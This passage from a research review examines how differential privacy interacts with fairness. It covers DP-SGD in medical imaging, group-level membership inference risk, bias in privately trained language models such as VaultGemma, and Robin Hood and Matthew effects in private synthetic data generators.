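Other medical results are less reassuring. According to Berrada and colleagues, a 2021 study of private health care models by Suriyakumar and colleagues found that larger groups had more influence on the models' predictions for chest X-rays, but found no systematic difference in accuracy between the sexes. A model can thus learn mostly from the majority without a visible accuracy gap, as long as the majority's patterns also suit the minority.

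In *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, Huang and Xie (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained network on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of seven types of skin lesion, about two thirds of them ordinary moles. Under DP-SGD, accuracy on the majority was high almost from the start, while accuracy on the minority rose quickly and then slowed. Their method therefore spends more of the privacy budget early, when the model is learning the rare types. It starts with a high clipping bound and little noise, then lowers the bound and adds more noise in later stages.

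At ε = 3, this raised overall accuracy from 78.5% under plain DP-SGD to 80.7%, and at ε = 16 from 80.5% to 82.0%. The gain over the best earlier adaptive method was about one point, although the abstract reports 2.15. Accuracy rose for both the majority and the minority. The study has no non-private baseline, so it cannot show how much of the minority's disadvantage comes from DP. The privacy guarantee is also weak, because δ was 10⁻³, ten times 1/n, where n is the number of records. The imbalance is between types of lesion, not groups of patients.

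Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025 and found only five that examined how DP affects fairness. Three of the five were led by Tayebi Arasteh, who is also an author of the review, so the evidence comes from few independent teams. The results vary with the setting. In a study of speech disorders, for instance, private training harmed some age groups more than others.

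The review also shows that the accuracy lost to private training varies with the type of data. Private chest X-ray models lost a few points at ε near 10, while the accuracy of a model for skin photographs fell from 69% without privacy to 61% at ε = 10 and 43% at ε = 3. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute such losses largely to small or varied datasets, and note that most of the reviewed studies did not test several privacy budgets. Few studies looked at combined groups such as older women, and almost none tried to make private training fairer.

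### When the public data differ from the private data

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) compared a pretrained private model with one trained from scratch, using datasets that contain misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can judge the bird by its background and fail on the few waterbirds shown on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a model can similarly use gender to guess hair colour.

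For CelebA, they fine-tuned a network pretrained on public photographs. For Waterbirds, they had to train from scratch because its bird images overlap with the public set, and the privacy guarantee would not protect images the model had already seen. They used batches of 1,024 and values of ε from 1 to 128, and kept the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

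On CelebA, both average and worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased and privacy weakened. On Waterbirds, increasing ε did not improve worst-group accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network without pretraining fails to learn features that generalise, in which case reducing the noise would not help. Waterbirds is also far smaller than CelebA, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

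Xu and Chen tested the role of pretraining more directly. They pretrained networks on ordinary images without privacy, then fine-tuned them at ε = 3 on rotated images. Larger rotations made the private data less similar to the pretraining data. The table gives overall accuracy on rotated test images.

| Dataset and network | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
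| CIFAR-10, small network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

ResNet-18, the larger network, did best on unrotated photographs and worst on photographs rotated by 45 degrees or more. Xu and Chen explain the decline with their theory of how features stand out from noise, in which a pretrained network's response to a rotated feature is proportional to the cosine of the angle. At 67.5 degrees, only 38% of the response remains, so fine-tuning starts from a higher loss. If that loss is higher than at a random starting point, pretraining gives a worse result than training from scratch.

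X-rays look even less like photographs, yet Berrada and colleagues' pretrained model lost little accuracy on them. The amount of private data may explain the difference, because with enough of it a model can adapt its features despite the noise. Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 170,000 images in batches of 4,096, while Xu and Chen had at most 10,000 images and used batches of 256.

Public data does not represent all groups equally. Xu and Chen cite an estimate that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet, a common pretraining set, come from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together. If a minority's images look less like the pretraining data, pretraining should help that minority less. The rotation test did not examine this effect, because it rotated every image in the same way and measured only overall accuracy.

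### Whose records are easiest to identify

Groups can also differ in how well a model protects their privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues used a strong version of this attack, which works as follows:

1. Train many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half of them with the record and half without.
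2. Note how confident each shadow model is in the record's true label, and fit one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not.
3. Ask the target model about the record and compare how likely its confidence is under the two curves.

The tested models were trained without DP. The table gives the share of training records that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of records from outside the training set (about 3% for Waterbirds, which has too few minority pictures for the stricter test). The minority group is the one for which the shortcut is misleading and accuracy is lowest.

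| Dataset | Other group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| CelebA | 0.27% | 4.6% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 7.5% | 6.3% |

On Waterbirds, the attack identified almost a third of the minority group's records but did no better than chance on the other group. A model that doesn't learn a general rule for a group memorises its examples instead, and the attack detects this. The satellite images were the exception. When Zhang and colleagues merged their 62 classes into four, most groups became less exposed to the attack, but one minority group stayed as exposed as before.

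Balancing methods did not reduce the minority group's privacy risk. Group DRO raised accuracy on that group, but the attack still identified 4.6% of its records on CelebA and 31.1% on Waterbirds. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data gave similar results. These methods change how the model uses its features but do not remove what it has memorised.

### How far DP evens out the risk

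The definition of DP puts the same ceiling on everyone's risk. If an attack wrongly flags a share f of outside records, it can correctly identify at most

e^ε · f + δ

of the training records, in any group. With f = 0.1% and a negligible δ, the ceiling is 0.27% at ε = 1, which is how exposed the better-protected group on CelebA was without any privacy. An attack as successful as the one on the CelebA minority is impossible unless ε is above about 3.8. At ε = 8 the formula gives almost 300%, so it rules nothing out.

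Private training usually leaks less than the ceiling allows. Berrada and colleagues measured this by adding an unusual image to a set of handwritten digits and training hundreds of thousands of models with and without it. They scored an attack that tried to detect the image by its share of correct detections minus its share of false alarms. At ε = 8, where the ceiling is 100 points, the attack scored 31 points with 60,000 training images and 67 points with 100. An unusual record is easier to detect in a smaller training set, which may explain why records from scarce groups are more exposed.

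When Zhang and colleagues attacked their private models, stricter privacy budgets reduced the risk for the most exposed group on CelebA but barely changed the average risk. The stricter budgets also lowered accuracy for the worst-served group on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the risk was about the same at every ε. The shadow models used in the attack were trained without DP, so an attacker who imitated the private training more closely might have found more leakage.

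The stated ε is the same upper limit for everyone, but people still receive different amounts of protection. It is usually calculated as if every example's gradient were as long as the clipping bound at every step, although many gradients are shorter and reveal less. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tracked the gradient lengths during training and calculated a separate ε for each example. An example's ε grows roughly with the square root of the sum of its squared gradient lengths, so an example whose gradients are always half as long as the bound has about half the stated ε.

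On CIFAR-10, with a stated ε of 7.8, the ε of individual examples ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of examples reached the maximum. On handwritten digits, an easier task, only about 3% did. The examples with the highest loss at the end of training had the highest ε, with a correlation above 0.9 between ε and the logarithm of the loss. So the people the model serves worst also tend to get the weakest privacy.

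Groups with lower accuracy also had weaker privacy protection. The average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest, although all classes had the same number of pictures. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network to classify gender in photographs of faces. The average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian faces, which had the lowest accuracy, than for Indian faces, which had the highest. The Asian group was the smallest, with about 2,000 pictures, but the Indian group was the second smallest, with about 2,800, while the white group had about 7,000. Low accuracy predicted weaker protection better than small group size did.

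These individual values describe one training run and are not guarantees fixed in advance. They also depend on private data, so a developer can safely tell each person their own value but no one else's, or publish averages with added noise.

Whether DP narrows the difference in risk between groups depends partly on how an auditor measures it. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier audits missed much of the risk because they used the same cutoff for all records, or for all records in a group. A stricter audit sets a cutoff for each record, but it needs hundreds of models per record. Auditing 600 digits with 400 models each would take 240,000 models. Yang, Huang and colleagues instead leave a random half of the audited records out of each model's training data, so the same 400 models can be used to audit all 600 digits.

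They measured the attacker's advantage over guessing for each of the ten digits and calculated the gap between the most and least exposed. Their stricter audit put this gap at 4.9 points under ordinary training and 3.5 under DP-SGD. The two older audits put it at 2.5 and 1.2 points under ordinary training and found no reduction under DP-SGD. If the stricter audit is right, DP reduced the gap by a little over a quarter, though the task was simple and no digit was underrepresented.

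Yang and colleagues found that groups with longer gradients faced greater privacy risk. They designed a version of DP-SGD that adapts the clipping bound to each group, and they report that it makes this risk more equal. Their finding implies tighter bounds for groups with long gradients, whereas DPSGD-F loosens the bounds for those groups to protect their accuracy. A looser bound lets a model learn more from a group but also reveal more about each member.

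Yu and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to underserved examples has the same drawback. They suggest that data holders could instead collect more data from the groups at highest risk. More records would improve a group's signal without increasing any one person's influence, but this requires finding more people willing to contribute.

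## Language models and synthetic data

Most of the models described so far predict a label, so researchers can measure bias by comparing accuracy between groups. Models that generate text or synthetic records seldom have one right answer to compare with. Bias in generated text usually means stereotyped associations, such as completing "the woman worked as" and "the man worked as" with different jobs. In synthetic data it can also mean distorted proportions, such as a group making up 5% of the real records but 12% of the synthetic ones.

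### Fine-tuning a small language model

The most detailed evidence that DP strengthens stereotypes comes from Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a public language model with 82 million parameters, on 1.8 million rows of Wikipedia text, without DP and at ε = 3, 10, 20 and 100. They expected noise to hide rare word pairings first. For example, if "doctor" appears with "he" more often than with "she", a private model may learn only the common pairing.

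They measured gender bias in six ways:

- the difference in toxicity between the texts the model writes after matched prompts, such as "the man works as" and "the woman works as"
- the same difference in negative sentiment
- how unevenly each occupation appears alongside male and female words
- how far the share of male words departs from half after prompts that name a profession but no gender
- two measures of the distance between the model's next-word probabilities after matched prompts

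Bias was higher with DP than without it on all six, and it tended to fall as ε rose, with occasional spikes. The table gives average toxicity scores after male and female prompts. Its last column covers race and religion and shows how often the model rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its opposite.

| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Difference | Stereotype preferred |
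|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1% |
| ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

The private models produced more toxic text after female prompts than the model did before fine-tuning, so private training made this bias worse in absolute terms. But the difference in toxicity between female and male prompts grew as privacy weakened, which is hard to explain if noise is the cause.

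On race and religion, fine-tuning on Wikipedia reduced the preference for stereotypes, and DP made that reduction smaller. No private model preferred stereotypes more than the original model did. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,041 sentence pairs, which implies that the models at ε = 3 and without DP differed on only 30 of them. A larger model, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same trend.

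Srivastava and colleagues' private models predicted text much worse than their non-private one, with a perplexity of 30 to 35 against about 20 (lower is better). They trained in batches of 16, whereas the X-ray models that kept their accuracy under DP used batches of 4,096. Better-tuned private training might have shown a smaller effect.

### Are rare pairings learned worse?

To find the cause, Srivastava and colleagues collected sentences with at least five female words and others with at least five male words. The sentences with female words had larger gradients and higher perplexity during training, and DP widened the difference in gradient size. Clipping removes more from large gradients, so they concluded that DP limits what the model learns from text about women.

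This test compares text about women with text about men, but their explanation concerns stereotyped pairings and unusual ones. An experiment in their appendix comes closer to testing it. They changed male words to female ones in half of the training text and female words to male ones in the other half, so that each gender appeared in contexts written about the other. Without DP, perplexity was 37.0 on the text changed from male to female and 37.6 on the text changed from female to male. At ε = 50, it was 57.8 and 58.8. The second figure is about 2% higher in both cases, so DP made the model worse at both kinds of text about equally.

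A study of facts gives better evidence that private training makes rare pairings harder to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented statements, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the pretrained model recalled facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those seen 900 times. A common stereotype could pass such a threshold while its rarer opposite did not, though the study did not test stereotypes.

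### Adding sentences with the gender swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, such as "she is a doctor" for "he is a doctor". Srivastava and colleagues used a list of 124 word pairs and made copies of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data.

The copies lowered bias on every measure in both private and non-private models, and reduced the extra bias that DP had added. The correlation between the share of data copied and this extra bias was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words, −0.73 for occupations, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. With only five shares tested, a correlation weaker than about −0.88 could plausibly be due to chance, which applies to all but the first.

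In the swapped-text experiment, the toxicity measure was 0.027 without DP, 0.098 at ε = 50, and 0.065 at ε = 50 with augmentation. Augmentation therefore removed just under half of the increase under DP. Perplexity hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from a generally better model.

Augmentation weakens the privacy guarantee for each original sentence, because the sentence and its swapped copy are two training examples. If the guarantee is ε for a single example, it is only about 2ε for the pair. A developer can avoid this by clipping the two together as one record. The method also depends on words that have a clear opposite, which are easier to find for gender than for race or religion. Srivastava and colleagues tested it only for male and female words.

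### Detecting toxic comments

The older measures apply when a pretrained language model is used as a classifier. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the last three layers of BERT, an earlier language model, to detect toxic comments at ε from 0.5 to 9. They used a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and a smaller hate speech dataset from the University of California, Berkeley.

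Equalised odds improved for most groups as privacy became stricter, but through levelling down, meaning that the rates for different groups moved closer together because they all fell. At ε = 0.5, the share of toxic comments that the model caught fell from 81% to 64% on Jigsaw and from 62% to 37% on the Berkeley data.

Islam and colleagues prefer measures based on AUC, and with these they find that private models are 4% to 11% more biased for several identity groups. These measures fall whenever the model gets worse at separating toxic from harmless comments, for any reason. Overall AUC fell by 7.4 points on Jigsaw, so much of the reported bias reflects a general loss of accuracy.

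The losses also did not follow group size. On Jigsaw, AUC fell by 9.7 points for comments that mention men and 7.9 for those that mention women, the two largest groups, with more than 6,500 training comments each. It fell by only 0.8 points for comments about transgender people, a group with 445. The gap between men and transgender people shrank from 9.8 points to 1.0, but this result is uncertain because the test data had just 26 toxic comments about transgender people. On the Berkeley data, the same gap widened from 5.6 to 10.3 points.

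On Jigsaw, the private model became much more likely to rate harmless comments that mention Black people as more toxic than toxic comments that do not. The measure of how well it ranks these comments fell by 9.8 points, the largest drop of any group. A moderation system built on such a model would wrongly remove more posts about Black people.

### Models pretrained with DP

Private fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the model learned from its public text, so researchers need a language model trained privately throughout to see how DP affects stereotypes from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model of this kind that Google released in 2025. Google trained it with ε at most 2 on the same mixture of web pages, code and articles as its Gemma 2 models, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences for 100,000 steps.

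The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it allows a model to learn a stereotype repeated across thousands of documents. Google's own documents include no test of whether this model learned any. The technical report gives scores on general benchmarks and describes finding no memorised training text. The model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, warns that models can reflect social biases in their training data and advises developers to monitor for them, but contains no bias score.

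Tenorio and colleagues ran the missing test in 2026, and their sentence-scoring results showed less bias. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50 is neutral.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters, DP | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no DP | Gemma 2, 2 billion, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
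| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

WinoBias tests whether a model can identify which person in a sentence "he" or "she" refers to. In type 1 sentences, the answer depends on knowing which sex usually does a job, while in type 2 the grammar determines it. Tenorio and colleagues infer that DP weakens learned associations between gender and occupation. The type 2 result is evidence against this, because a model without those associations should score near 50 there too, but VaultGemma leaned towards the stereotype as much as the other two models did.

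The comparison also lacks a true non-private baseline. Gemma 2 was trained on the same data but has twice the parameters, and Gemma 3 is the same size but belongs to a later family. VaultGemma is by far the weakest of the models in general knowledge, answering 11% of questions correctly on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40% for the Gemma 3 model. Some of its neutrality may be the result of having learned less.

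Results for generated text were mixed. With prompts taken from Wikipedia, VaultGemma described men and women with more equal respect than the other two models did, with a gap of 0.8 points against 5.4 for Gemma 3 and 4.0 for Gemma 2. With a second set of prompts, VaultGemma had a larger gap in sentiment between the sexes, at 2.2 points against about 0.4 for the others. It wrote toxic text less often than they did for both sexes. The remaining tests were uninformative because the models could not do the tasks. For instance, VaultGemma answered 31% to 36% of three-option multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

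Work by Ramesh and colleagues may explain why sentence scoring looks better than the other tests. They fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and found that private models spread their next-word probabilities over more words. A flatter distribution shrinks every preference, including one for a stereotype. It also makes false statements more likely, because some of the probability goes to wrong answers. A private model can therefore score closer to neutral between two fixed sentences while the text it generates improves little.

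### Why noise on counts evens out group sizes

Flattening is easiest to follow in a model made only of counts. Ramesh and colleagues built one from 200 statements about which person eats which food in which place. They added random noise to the count of every possible word pair and set negative results to zero. The model then assigned probability to pairs that never occurred in the data and produced more false statements as the noise grew.

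Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and organisations release them so that others can analyse the data without seeing anyone's record. Many private generators start from marginals, which are tables that count the records with each combination of values. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) gives an example with sex and race. The real table has 24 white men, 33 white women, 13 Black men and 47 Black women, and the synthetic one has 22, 35, 10 and 46. The synthetic table has only three fewer Black men, but they are the smallest group, so the error is 23% of their real number.

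To see how such errors can favour a small group, take 10,000 records, with 9,500 from a majority and 500 from a minority. The generator counts each group by ten age bands and ten occupations, which gives 100 cells per group. For simplicity, each group is spread evenly over its cells. If the generator splits a budget of ε = 1 over 20 tables like this one, the noise in each cell has an average size of 20. It then proceeds as follows:

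1. Count the people in each cell. A majority cell holds 95 and a minority cell 5.
2. Add the noise. It is as often positive as negative, so the average count stays the same, but about 39% of minority cells fall below zero, against 0.4% of majority cells.
3. Set every negative count to zero. The upward errors remain and many of the downward ones disappear, so the average rises.
4. Divide each count by the new total, and draw artificial records with these probabilities.

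A cell with a true count of c gains on average

(b / 2) · e^(−c/b)

people in step 3, where b is the average size of the noise. An empty cell gains 10 people, and a cell of 95 gains almost none.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Real people per cell | 95 | 5 |
| Average after noise | 95 | 5 |
| Average after negatives become zero | 95.1 | 12.8 |
| Total over 100 cells | 9,509 | 1,279 |
| Share of the synthetic data | 88.1% | 11.9% |

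The minority's share has risen from 5% to 11.9%. It would rise to 31% with noise of average size 100, but only to 5.9% with noise of average size 5. The effect depends on cells with small counts. If the table held just the two group totals, noise of average size 20 would almost never push either total below zero, and the shares would stay close to the real ones.

### Robin Hood and Matthew

In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) looked for this pattern in three private generators. They used census and hospital records, customer purchases and handwritten digits, and produced 100 synthetic datasets for each setting.

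PrivBayes breaks the data into small tables, adds noise to the counts and removes the negative ones, as in the example. It made group sizes more equal, and the effect was stronger with stricter privacy and with more unequal data. Ganev and colleagues call this the Robin Hood effect.

PATE-GAN had the opposite effect, which Ganev and colleagues call the Matthew effect, after the Gospel saying that those who have will be given more. Its generator is a neural network that learns to produce realistic records, and an ensemble of PATE teacher models votes on whether each record is real. On census records, it produced hardly any members of the smaller sex once that sex made up less than 10% of the data, at every ε except the strictest. On hospital records, the same happened below 25%. When Ganev and colleagues removed 90% of the images of the digit 8, PATE-GAN produced no 8s at all, even with the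 privacy noise switched off, so noise cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that teachers trained mostly on large classes learn to recognise only those classes as real.

The third generator, DP-WGAN, is a neural network trained with DP-SGD. It mostly kept the original proportions of the two sexes when ε was above 0.1. Below that, the privacy budget ran out after a few training steps and group sizes looked random.

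### Whether evened counts help the minority

Ganev and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real people's data. The classifiers lost more accuracy on the minority than on the majority, whether the generator had reduced the minority's share of the data or increased it.

The extra people that PrivBayes adds come from noise, so they contain no information about the minority. Suppose the cells in the example also record income, and that in one combination of age and occupation every real person is a high earner, 190 in the majority and 10 in the minority. After PrivBayes adds noise and removes negative counts, the majority averages 190 high earners and 10 low earners. The minority averages 16 high earners and 10 low earners, so a pattern that held for every real person is now weak. In about 30% of cases, low earners outnumber high earners in the minority,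 and a classifier learns to predict low incomes for that group. This happens to the majority in about 0.02% of cases.

On census and hospital records, classifiers trained on synthetic data from PATE-GAN were more accurate for both groups than private classifiers trained directly on the real records, at any ε below 10, even though the synthetic data contained very few members of the minority. However, at ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and the outcome, which the researchers had removed from the real data by balancing it. A classifier trained on the synthetic data could therefore learn to discriminate by sex.

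In classifiers trained on real census records, private training reduced accuracy more for women than for men, and this gap appeared at weaker privacy levels when women were scarcer in the data. When women made up half of the records, the gap appeared only at ε of 0.1 or below. It appeared at ε of 1 or below when they made up 10% or 25%, at 10 or below when they made up 5%, and at 100 or below when they made up 1%.

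Evening out group counts can help a small group when decisions are based on those counts. Ganev and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kuppam and colleagues, in which allocating funds according to private statistics could give smaller districts more money and larger ones less, because of error in the statistics.

### Building balance into the generator

Newer generators are designed to balance groups. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) presents FLIP, which draws equal numbers of men and women into each batch and penalises the generator if it does not produce both equally often. A second training phase moves the network's internal representations of men and women closer together, so that the rest of a record reveals as little as possible about the person's sex.

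The table compares FLIP with two earlier methods that combine fairness and privacy. Each figure is the percentage change relative to the real data, averaged over four census datasets. The first measure is the error of a classifier that predicts a person's sex from the rest of the record. The second is how evenly the sexes mix when an algorithm clusters the records. For both, higher is fairer. The last column is the AUC on each dataset's usual prediction task.

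| Generator | Error in guessing sex | Mixing of the sexes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreFair, ε = 3 | +26% | +5% | −16% |
| TabularARGN, ε = 3 | +13% | +11% | −6% |
| FLIP, ε = 3 | +68% | +21% | −10% |
| FLIP, no DP | +67% | +27% | −10% |

FLIP was the fairest private method by both measures, with a moderate loss in AUC. DP hardly changed the first measure but removed about a quarter of the gain in mixing. In further tests on census data, DP weakened the fairness step at most settings. A stronger fairness penalty offset some of this but lowered data quality. Removing every link with sex can also produce impossible records, such as a man recorded as a wife. These tests provide little evidence about the effect of scarce data, because both sexes are well represented in the datasets.

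Developers can also repair unfairness after generating the private synthetic data. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) applied standard fairness methods to classifiers trained on data from AIM, a leading private generator based on marginals. They tested the methods on two sets of income records, records of re-arrests and a dataset with deliberately added bias. Any calculation that uses only the synthetic data keeps the original ε, so these repairs use no further privacy budget.

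DP alone often made the classifiers less fair, and fairness corrections partly reversed this. Methods that adjust a finished classifier's predictions gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy across privacy budgets. One of them changes predictions near the cutoff to favour the disadvantaged group. Reweighting the synthetic records before training also narrowed gaps reliably, especially in demographic parity, but it often reduced accuracy more. Adding a fairness constraint to training kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected classifier but narrowed the gaps less.
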